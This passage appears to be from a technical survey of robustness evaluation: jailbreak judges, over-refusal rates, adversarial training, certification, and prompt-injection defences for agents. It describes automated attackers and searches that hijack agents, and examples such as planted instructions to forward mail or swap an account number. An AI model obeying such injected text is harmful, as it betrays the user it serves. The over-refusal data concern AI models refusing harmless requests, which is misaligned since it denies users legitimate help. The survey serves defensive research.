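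These misses also make it harder for a jailbreak to be included in the leaderboard's main count. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if the judge marks it as successful on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemistry. If the judge always missed 23.6% of successes, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach 75% on average. They still found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 by random search, so the judge probably misses less when an attack is strong. Their sample was also roughly balanced between flagged and unflagged answers for the two weaker models, so error rates in an ordinary test could differ.

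The formula requires s and f to be the same in the human-labelled sample and in the test. The correction still works if only the share of harmful answers changes, whereas a precision figure carried over from the sample would be wrong. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the judges' accuracy changed with the attack and the model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that when accuracy varies like this, using one set of labels to correct several models can bias the comparison between them.

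The bias grows as the denominator, s − f, shrinks. A judge with 54% accuracy on a balanced set has a denominator of 0.08, so an error of one percentage point in f can move the corrected rate by more than 12 points. For a judge close to chance, no correction helps much, and the tester needs a better judge or more human labels.

The safest approach is to collect human labels separately for each condition being compared. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) used 250 human labels to check the judge on four versions of an image-based attack. Replacing the judge's labels with human ones would have changed the success rates by between −3.4 and +7.2 percentage points. The paper's main orderings stayed the same, so the judge's errors didn't create the reported differences.

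### Small samples and unreported choices

Judges are only one source of noise. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) examine each stage of an evaluation, from choosing requests and searching for attacks to generating answers and labelling them. They argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable set-ups reinforce one another and can sometimes make it impossible to compare attacks or defences fairly.

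Success rates measured on small datasets are imprecise. For a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 requests and 5 points with 400. Suppose attacks succeed on 50 of 100 requests against one defence and on 40 of a different 100 against another. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 points, so the second defence might not be better. Testing both defences on the same requests usually narrows the interval. Drawing more answers to each request doesn't make up for having few requests, and the 6,642 labels in the coin-flip study come from only 100 requests.

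Choices that papers often don't report can affect results as much as the defence does. Bin Safi kept the model and the judge fixed and compared two sources of harmful requests. The non-refusal rate was 58.1% with one source and 42.8% with the other. Decisions about how to label answers had a similar effect. For example, a model asked how to steal card data may explain how to protect it instead, and a tester has to decide whether that is a refusal or an evasion. Such decisions, together with reconciling separate labelling sessions, raised one judge's non-refusal rate by 16.3 points on identical answers, while its compliance rate barely changed.

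Randomness in the judge looked less serious. The reference judge labelled every answer three times, and its labels differed on 12.1% of the Qwen model's answers. Most of these differences cancelled out, so the total compliance rate varied by only 0.4 points between passes. They wouldn't cancel out in a test that counts a behaviour as broken after a single flag, because an extra flag can add a success but a missing flag rarely removes one.

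Bin Safi asks researchers to publish the exact judge and its instructions, the counts for each label, the randomness settings, the source of the requests and details of any human labelling, none of which requires new experiments.

### What a defence costs its users

A defence can lower the attack success rate by making a model less useful. The most common measure of this cost is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of failure in 21 downloadable models, using ordinary and hateful or dangerous requests without an adaptive attacker. Their results on one benchmark, OR-Bench, included these:

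| Model | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Across all 21 models the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03), and Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures. A high refusal rate is therefore no evidence that a model is safe. However, the models differ in their training data and much else, and these differences could hide a trade-off within each model. Making a given model refuse more attacks might still worsen its result on the other measure. Testing a defence requires comparing the same model with and without it, as in the AgentDojo tests of PIGuard and other filters.

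The two judges that Hasan and Biswas used gave very similar over-refusal rates but disagreed much more about harmful compliance, probably because it is easier to recognise a refusal than to decide whether an answer is harmful. Papers that don't report over-refusal are therefore leaving out the easier of the two measurements.

Some papers combine a model's performance on harmful and harmless requests into one number. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of its refusals that are justified. The score depends on the proportion of harmful requests in the test. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. With 300 harmful and 500 harmless requests, its F1 score is 0.90. With 1,000 harmful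 requests among a million, which is closer to ordinary use, the score is 0.02, because nearly all its refusals are mistakes. The two refusal rates are the same in both cases and are more useful to a reader than the combined score.

The choice of harmless requests matters too. That paper drew 500 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, and a model that handles those well may still refuse a nurse's question about overdoses. Refusal rates also don't capture vague or wrong answers, or tasks that an agent abandons halfway.

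### Closed models that change

A tester who gets all of this right may still be unable to repeat the result, because companies can change an online model, or the filters around it, without announcing a new version. For this reason, *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) treats its findings as a snapshot of the systems between 20 August and 10 September 2025. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) put the same scientific questions to OpenAI's GPT models over 18 months and found that one model's prediction error shifted sharply within a day after an undocumented update. An attack success rate measured through the same kind of service could shift in the same way, although this study did not test safety.

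*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and that outsiders can't inspect a closed model's internals to check. It proposes repeating behavioural tests and, when they find no change, reporting how large a change they could have missed. An overall average can miss a change confined to a few kinds of behaviour, as it would have in one case.

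*A Coin Flip for Safety* avoided closed models, partly because of unannounced updates and partly because sending harmful answers for judgment often led to account suspensions. This makes the work easier to repeat, but it leaves out the systems that most people use. Concern about updates also leads many testers to choose small downloadable judges, whose weights never change, but Bin Safi's results show that such a judge can give the same wrong answer every time.

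For a closed model, the best available practice is to test it with and without the defence in the same period, record the dates and version names, and keep every answer. Other researchers can then apply a different judge to the same text, even after the company has withdrawn the model. Publishing the answers is harder because some may be dangerous. Bin Safi released all the labels but restricted access to the answers, so anyone can recompute the rates but needs permission to check the labels.

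## Adversarial training and filters against new attacks

Athalye and colleagues retested nine image defences in 2018, and the two that kept their claimed accuracy both relied on adversarial training. Adversarial training is still the main way to make a classifier robust, and developers of language models now use versions of it. Filters and restrictive system designs leave the model unchanged and control what reaches it or what it can do. Attacks that the developer never saw are the hard test for all of these defences.

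### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|d\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+d),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which developers approximate with a short attack. The outer minimum is the developer's search for weights that limit the damage. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used this procedure on CIFAR-10:

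1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 labelled images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack every image with ten steps of projected gradient descent, each of size 2/255, within a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute a loss that combines performance on the attacked images with performance on the originals.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss, discard the attacked images and take the next batch.

Training on a fixed list of attacks would reuse stored images instead of searching for new attacks as the model changes. For example, a toy classifier might have two inputs with weights 2 and −1, where a higher score favours the right label. The worst change lowers the first input by ε and raises the second by ε, which reduces the score by 3ε. If training then moves the weights to 2 and 1, the stored change reduces the score by only ε, because raising the second input now helps. An attacker who searches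 again will lower both inputs and reduce the score by 3ε, as before. A developer who trained and tested on the stored change would wrongly report a threefold improvement.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that generating fresh attacks with a ten-step method makes a training iteration take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, used a variant that needs less computation, called free adversarial training. It repeats each batch several times, and each backward pass through the network computes both the gradient that improves the attack and the gradient that updates the weights.

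Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. For example, a classifier might be able to use either one strong feature, which has size 1 and points to the right label 95% of the time, or 100 weak ones. Each weak feature averages 0.05 in the direction of the right label, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. Their sum averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, so it is almost never wrong. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.1 can move that average to −5, which makes the sum almost always wrong, but this shift is too small to change the sign of the strong feature. Adversarial training therefore favours the strong feature, which lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs from almost 100% to 95%.

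*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy in real classifiers, using all 186 adversarially trained models on *RobustBench*. Depending on the dataset and norm, their average accuracy on unaltered images was 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points below that of the best ordinary classifier. Part of that gap exists because the best ordinary classifiers also have better architectures. The gap was 3.5 to 17.5 points when the models were compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, and 4.0 to 14.0 points when only exact matches counted.

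### A leaderboard with no new models since 2024

When Bunzel examined *RobustBench* in July 2026, its newest entry dated from 2024. The same method, MeanSparse, held first place in all four rankings. (CIFAR-100 is a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.)

| Ranking | Budget | Leader's ordinary accuracy | Leader's robust accuracy | Best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
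| CIFAR-10, l2 | 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

MeanSparse is a small addition to networks that other teams had already trained. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, pass the training images through a finished network and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel, a group of internal values that respond to the same pattern. They then replace any value a that lies close to its channel's mean:

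$$a'=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the picture, but an attacker can exploit them. The step raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

MeanSparse also masks gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge, because its output is flat near the mean. This is a reason for caution, since many masking components failed when they were retested in 2018 and 2020. In the designers' own tests, however, the networks also did better against black-box attacks, and an attack designed with full knowledge of the added step lowered the scores only slightly. Because MeanSparse is added after training, an attack that defeated it would probably remove only the 1.6 points it added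 on CIFAR-10 and leave the other 73.7. K-winners-take-all, the component that failed almost completely in 2020, was part of the network during training and made the trained network worse.

Those 73.7 points belong to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, who had asked whether more computing power could solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial images, and fitted a formula to the results. With N weights and D images of perfect quality, it has the form

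$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E.$$

Larger networks and more data shrink the first two terms but not E, so the fitted curve levels off near 90% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of that year's leading chips. Their best network had used just over 10²¹. The details of an extrapolation across nine powers of ten deserve little trust, and a better training method would change the curve. Still, later results have not contradicted the prediction that scale alone would bring slow progress.

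They also showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small study they estimated that human accuracy on attacked images is also about 90%, because roughly one image in ten no longer looks like its original label. A perturbation within the 8/255 budget can therefore sometimes change what a 32 by 32 pixel image shows, although small perturbations are convenient mainly because they are assumed not to. By this estimate, the leader's 75.28% is about 15 points below what can fairly be expected on a test with these labels, instead of 25.

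### New images, norms and kinds of change

Adversarial training protects less well on new images than on training images, even against a familiar attack. One of the leading CIFAR-10 networks that Amini and colleagues examined withstood a version of projected gradient descent on 93.4% of its training images but only 73.9% of test images. Its ordinary accuracy fell much less, from 99.2% to 93.3%. Longer training can widen the gap. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates this effect, known as robust overfitting, on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then drops significantly as training continues.

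Changing the attack's norm does far more damage, as the tests by Scionis and colleagues showed. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, attacked ten *RobustBench* models in three norms and likewise reports worst-case failures that a test in a single norm hides. Such failures are to be expected from the training objective, because an l-infinity budget permits a small change to every colour value but forbids a large change to a few, so training never includes those large changes.

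Adversarial training works less consistently against image changes that no norm describes well. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), further training on attacked images helped models cope with unfamiliar structural changes, but not with unfamiliar colours.

### When robust models fail together

An attacker without access to a model can attack a public substitute and hope the result carries over. Awad and colleagues tested whether adversarial training makes such attacks easier. They adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet with the free method, picked four small ones as substitutes and eight larger ones as targets, and did the same with ordinarily trained versions. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 images after an attack on the substitute, so lower numbers mean the attack carried over better.

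| Substitute | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Attacks developed on robust substitute models transferred better to both robust and non-robust targets than attacks developed on non-robust substitutes, and they transferred best to other robust models. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes different networks rely on similar features and therefore share weaknesses.

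They used a budget of 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet, and counted any wrong label as a success. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that such a test overstates transfer, because a change that large can fool many models even if they share no weakness. They cut the budget to 4/255 and used only images that every model classified correctly beforehand. Attacks then transferred between four adversarially trained classifiers 1.4% to 13.6% of the time. Direct attacks on the same four succeeded 14% to 42% of the time, so transferred attacks worked between a tenth and a third as often. Attacks on an ordinary network almost never worked on its robust counterpart (0.4%). Robust classifiers do seem to share weaknesses, but the 13.16% figure greatly overstates the danger at a normal budget.

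The results looked worse for models that answer questions about images. Wang and colleagues paired one language model with three robust image encoders in turn. Attacks designed for one encoder succeeded against another 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, while direct attacks succeeded only about 13% to 14% of the time.

Purifiers, filters that clean an image before it reaches an ordinary classifier, did worst. They blur the image, compress it or rebuild it with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind most image generators. Eight of them held up fairly well against an attack that did not account for them. Wang and colleagues then attacked a ninth, lightweight purifier and sent the same images through the others. The attack succeeded 58% of the time against the most resistant and 96% against the least. The average was 80.4%, a figure that includes the classifier with no purifier.

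However, all of these pipelines ended in the same classifier, which the attacker could study in full. An attacker who doesn't know the classifier would presumably do worse. Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier doesn't guarantee success, since attacks made through simple blurring got past the stronger diffusion purifiers only 7% to 16% of the time in most cases. That is fair evidence that purifiers share weaknesses, but the 80% figure still doesn't estimate the risk to a private system. The result does show that switching between purifiers at random offers little protection, because the same image can defeat most of them.

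### Training language models

For language models, the inner maximum is hard to find because there is no small budget to search and gradients are a poor guide to text. Searching for a strong prompt injection can take hundreds of queries per task, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, consider impractical for building a training set of thousands. Developers commonly run an automated attacker against the original model, save every attack that works and train on the collection. This is much closer to training on a fixed list of attacks than to the procedure for images. OpenAI came closer to the image procedure with GPT-Red, an attacker trained together with its targets. GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks but still often failed against the new attacker of Yin and colleagues.

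Researchers can avoid the search through text by attacking the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Let h stand for the layers up to some point and g for the rest. Training then uses

$$\max_{\|v\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+v),\,y\big),$$

where v is a vector added between the two. Activations vary smoothly, so gradients work again, and nobody has to write any jailbreaks. The difficulty moves to ε. Some of the altered activations may correspond to no possible prompt, while a real jailbreak may produce a larger change than the budget allows. A model could withstand every v in training and still fail against text.

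A third approach uses more computation when the model answers. The model first writes out some reasoning, so it can compare a planned action with what the user asked for. He et al. trained agents to check two things before each action: whether the material they have just read contains any instructions, and whether each planned action serves a goal the user set. Outside material may supply details for that goal but can't authorise a new one.

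The checks may have contributed less to security than to usefulness. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a set of disguised injections succeeded 46.2% of the time before training, 3.6% after training that rewarded only the right outcome, without the checks, and 1.4% after training with the complete method. The share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 31.9% to 45.5% with outcome rewards alone and to 58.1% with the complete method. But the complete method also adds a reward for individual words, which compares how likely each word would be if the model were told to ignore the injection with how likely it would be if the model were told to obey it. Comparing the complete method with outcome-only training therefore doesn't show how much the checks and the word-level reward each contributed.

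### Does a larger model help?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, first released in 2024, Howe, McKenzie and Hollinsworth trained models of many sizes on classification tasks such as spotting spam. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer attack examples but more computation to improve.

The study also compared how much computation each side needs. If the developer multiplies the computation used for adversarial training by k, the attacker has to multiply theirs by kˢ to keep the same success rate. When s is 1, both sides need the same proportional increase. In tests on Pythia, a family of open models, s was below 1 at every size. At s = 0.5, for example, a developer who used 100 times as much computation would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. Howe and colleagues nevertheless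 think the defence might win in the long run, because the results kept shifting in its favour with larger models and more training, though this extrapolates from small models and simple tasks.

The 2026 results of He and colleagues fit the first finding. With no added defence, an evolutionary search hijacked an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B in 17.5% of 40 test cases, one built on Qwen3.6-27B in 70% and one built on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in 92.5%. The three models differ in many ways besides size. Llama-3.1-8B also completes only 40% of its ordinary tasks, so it is likely to fail often at an attacker's tasks too.

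### More attacks, weaker agents

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported that agents trained on a larger collection of prompt injections were easier to hijack. In the experiment, He and colleagues ran two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks on Qwen3-4B and 27% on Llama-3.1-8B, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and 25%.

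He and colleagues then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In imitation, the agent learned to copy what the original model does when there is no injection. In reinforcement learning, it acted on its own and earned a reward for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's. The test used 40 tasks from AgentDojo and three attacks absent from training, one static and two that kept changing. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack did best. The last row is for a third attacker that they built afterwards.

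| Source of training attacks | Attacks collected (Qwen / Llama) | Qwen, reinforcement | Qwen, imitation | Llama, reinforcement | Llama, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 / 1,671 | 27.5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 7,132 / 1,783 | 47.5% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| PIPETTE-Red | 8,299 / 2,112 | 20.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

The agent trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack in three of four comparisons. Out of 40 tasks, it was hijacked on 19 against 11 for its rival, then 11 against 10, 8 against 6, and 5 against 6. Only the first difference is large, and even its 95% interval, treating the two groups as independent, runs from about −1 to +41 percentage points. The agent with 19 failures also completed more ordinary tasks, 61% against 55%, so some of its rival's advantage may come from caution. These comparisons are all between trained agents.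 Zorz notes that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already hijacked the untrained Qwen3-4B on them, so neither collection left that model worse off than no training.

The proposed explanation is mode collapse, in which an attacker rewarded for each success finds a trick that works and reuses it across tasks. RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures to encourage variety, but these act on the wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick. Training an agent on thousands of successful attacks may therefore teach it to resist only a few tricks.

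To test this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection in an attacker's collection worked, and reduced the descriptions to a short dictionary of techniques. They then scored from 0 to 1 how well the dictionary explained injections from outside the collection. If an attacker keeps finding new techniques, the score should rise as its collection grows. For RL-Hammer, the score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. For PISmith, it stopped rising or gradually fell after the early rounds.

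PIPETTE-Red includes the score in its reward. A successful injection with a score E earns an extra 1 − E, so a familiar trick that the dictionary explains with a score of 0.9 earns an extra 0.1, and a new one with a score of 0.1 earns an extra 0.9. A failed attack earns nothing. PIPETTE-Red's dictionary reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the outside injections, and its attacks produced the most robust agent in all four settings. It also collected the most attacks, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. He and colleagues caution that the three collections differ in size and sampling as well as variety. The evidence that variety helps is therefore good but circumstantial, and training on equal numbers of attacks from each source would be a cleaner test.

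Llama completed fewer ordinary tasks after training by imitation, which otherwise looks like the safer training method in the table. It completed 40% of them before training and 15% to 16% after imitating on the first two collections. After imitating on PIPETTE-Red's attacks it completed 30%, and with the complete method, including the two checks, it completed 41%.

The agents trained by the complete method also did well against attackers that revised their injections about 250 times. The evolutionary search succeeded in 2.5% of cases on Llama, 5% on Qwen3.6-27B and 10% on GPT-OSS-20B. With 40 cases, the 95% interval around the 10% figure runs from about 3% to 24%. The search used 4-billion-parameter models to write and score its attacks and had no instructions specific to the defence, so a stronger attacker would probably do better.

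### What filters stop and what they throw away

An input filter can reject a jailbreak or a web page with hidden instructions, while an output filter can block a harmful answer. A developer can add or update either filter without retraining the model.

Filters learn from examples too, and can be just as uneven on unfamiliar ones. He and colleagues ran several defences on Qwen3-4B against five static attacks, each on 420 combinations of user task and injection:

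| Defence | Average attack success | Range over the five attacks | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 25.2–46.2% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 10.3% | 0.0–31.2% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 3.3% | 0.7–5.7% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL (system design) | 1.7% | 1.0–2.9% | 37.0% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE (training) | 0.5% | 0.0–1.4% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

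PromptGuard stopped two of the attacks every time but let through 31.2% of attempts using a third, so its average is a poor predictor of how well it would stop a new attack. PIGuard's results varied less across these attacks, but attacks succeeded against it more often on a second benchmark.

In this test both filters discarded the whole document when they found an injection. The agent then lacked the data it needed, which is why PromptGuard cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.5% to 25.5%. An attacker could keep an agent with such a filter from reading a document by planting an obvious injection in it.

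Without an attack, the filters did not measurably reduce performance. This is surprising because PIGuard nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks completed in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The two teams used different models and perhaps different settings, so developers would have to measure the effect on their own systems. Small error rates add up for agents. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents and an agent reads 20 documents per task, about 18% of tasks will lose at least one document.

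### Limiting what untrusted text can do

CaMeL, a design from 2025, limits what an injection could achieve, whereas training and filters both try to recognise it. As He and colleagues describe it, the system splits the agent into two models. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads the emails and web pages and extracts the information the plan needs, but has no tools. Suppose the user asks for a meeting summary and the notes contain an instruction to forward private mail. Even if the instruction fully deceives the quarantined model, the system does not forward the mail, because the plan contains no step that sends mail.

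This protection doesn't depend on the attack's wording, so it is the most promising defence against new attacks. The 1.7% in the table is higher than PIPETTE's 0.5%, but both figures come from static attacks. An attacker with a better search method can look for wording that the trained agent fails to recognise. Better wording can't add a step to a fixed plan, though it may still corrupt the information that a permitted step uses. For example, if the plan is to pay the invoice in an email, an attacker can put a false account number in that email without needing an extra step. The system must therefore also control which data may flow into which action.

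CaMeL makes the system less flexible. It lowered the share of ordinary tasks that Qwen3-4B completed from 61.9% to 57.7%, or four tasks out of 97, but Llama completed one more task with it than without. Small models wrote the plans in both cases, and a more capable planner might lose fewer tasks. The drop was larger under attack, from 44.5% of tasks with no defence to 37.0% with CaMeL.

Developers can apply the same principle without splitting the agent, by giving it only the permissions its job requires. Casper and Mindermann list this "least privilege" approach first among ten principles for managing agents. An agent that can read a calendar but not send mail can't leak the calendar by mail, however persuasive the attacker's text is.

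For some jobs, nobody can write the agent's plan in advance. If a user asks an agent to work through the requests in a shared inbox, for example, the instructions are in the untrusted text. The developer can refuse such jobs, ask the user to approve each action, or let the messages determine what the agent does next. With the last choice, security depends on whether the model or a filter can tell a colleague's request from an attacker's.

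## What robustness certificates prove

A certificate is a mathematical argument that a classifier gives the same label to every input within a given budget of one image. A failed attack can't show this, because there may be an adversarial input that the attack didn't find. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate at the chosen budget. The true robust accuracy at that budget is at least this high.

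### Adding noise and counting votes

Randomised smoothing can produce certificates for a classifier of any size or design. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed classifier g from an ordinary classifier f. For any image, g returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every colour value.

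1. Make 100 noisy copies, run f on each, and take the most common label, say "cat", as the guess.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often f answers "cat".
3. From that count, compute a lower bound pA on the probability that f answers "cat". The bound holds with 99.9% confidence. No other label can then have a probability above pB = 1 − pA.
4. If pA is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise return "cat" with the certified radius

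$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. For pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, it gives 2.33 and −2.33, so with σ = 0.5, R is about 1.16. The smoothed classifier therefore returns "cat" after any change to the input with l2 length below 1.16.

The formula works because an attacker who shifts the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of each answer f gives can't change much. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. In the example, a shift of length 1 could cut the share of "cat" answers from 99% to 63%, which is still a majority, and a shift of 1.16 could cut it to 50%. They also proved that no larger radius follows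 from these probabilities alone.

A radius of 1.16 is too small to cover the usual budget of an attacker who can alter the whole image. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by c produces a change with an l2 length of c√3,072, or about 55c. The certificate therefore covers changes of about 5.4/255 to every value, and covering the usual 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, covering the usual 4/255 would require a radius of 6.1. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. Adding more noise makes larger radii possible but also obscures the picture, which lowers accuracy. The classifier they used for a radius of 0.5 had an ordinary accuracy of 67%, and the one for a radius of 3 had 44%.

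Progress since then looks modest. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 24.8% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 2, though the two studies may have used different test images.

The guarantee is statistical, with up to a 0.1% chance per image that the radius is wrong, so a test on 10,000 images could include about ten invalid certificates. It also applies to g, not to f, and nobody can compute g exactly. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. In everyday use, a system would classify perhaps 100 noisy copies of an image, which took 0.15 seconds, and abstain if the vote was close. With 100 copies it abstained on 12% of ordinary images, and with 10,000 copies on 1%. Within the certified radius, the certificate rules out a confident wrong answer, but an attacker can still make the vote close enough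 that the system abstains.

### Calculating what a network can output

Unlike smoothing, which needs only the classifier's answers, formal verification uses the network's weights to calculate which outputs are possible across all inputs within the budget. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, finds the lowest and highest value that each internal unit could reach, layer by layer. An image gets a certificate if the correct label's score stays above all the others.

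The calculated ranges are often too wide. Suppose an input x can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, two internal units both copy it, and the margin in favour of the right label is the first unit minus the second, plus 0.15. The copies cancel, so the true margin is always 0.15. Interval propagation treats the two units as if they could vary separately and gets a range from −0.05 to 0.35, which doesn't rule out an error. Splitting the input range in half fixes this. The calculated margin is then between 0.05 and 0.25 for x from 0.4 to 0.5, and the same for x from 0.5 to 0.6. It is positive in both halves, so the label can be certified. Exact verifiers keep splitting until they prove the property or find a counterexample, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

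*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarises an annual contest that shows the current state of the art. The organisers ran 13 verifiers on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These figures aren't robustness rates, because the people who propose the problems choose how hard to make them.

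The CIFAR-100 classifiers in the contest had 2.5 to 3.8 million weights. Two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had only about 70,000 weights each. They labelled about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the budget was 1/255. The largest network had 138 million weights, but its problems started from changes to a single pixel, so its inclusion doesn't show that verifiers can handle ordinary budgets at that size. Other networks had up to 67 million weights but only two inputs. The difficulty of verifying a network depends on how much of the input the attacker controls as well as on the number of weights.

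The reliability of a proof also depends on the software that produced it. The competition's winner returned one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the verifier in fourth place returned 94 such answers. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers. This rounding can matter when an image is very close to the boundary between two labels. The organisers want each verifier to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

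Some researchers avoid the slow calculation by designing networks whose sensitivity they know in advance. If moving the input by a distance t never moves the score by more than Kt, then K bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. When a two-way classifier gives an input a score of m, no change to the input shorter than m/K can alter its answer. Multiplying the bounds of the separate layers gives a valid K, but often one too large to be useful. For example, ten layers that can each double a distance give K = 1,024, even if the network never stretches a change to a real input that much. Researchers therefore build layers that preserve distances, so that K is 1.

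*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to between one and two billion weights, while most earlier systems had 32 million or fewer. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at an l2 radius of 1, and the guarantee involves no sampling error. However, a radius of 1 allows each colour value to change by only two-thirds of one level if the change is spread evenly over a whole photograph.

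### Certified and measured accuracy

For six networks in the contest, the evidence gives both a floor and a ceiling. Kaulen trained them to be easy to certify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The last column of the table adds the undecided images to the certified ones, which gives the highest robust accuracy that each network could have. (TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.)

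| Dataset and l-infinity budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
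| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

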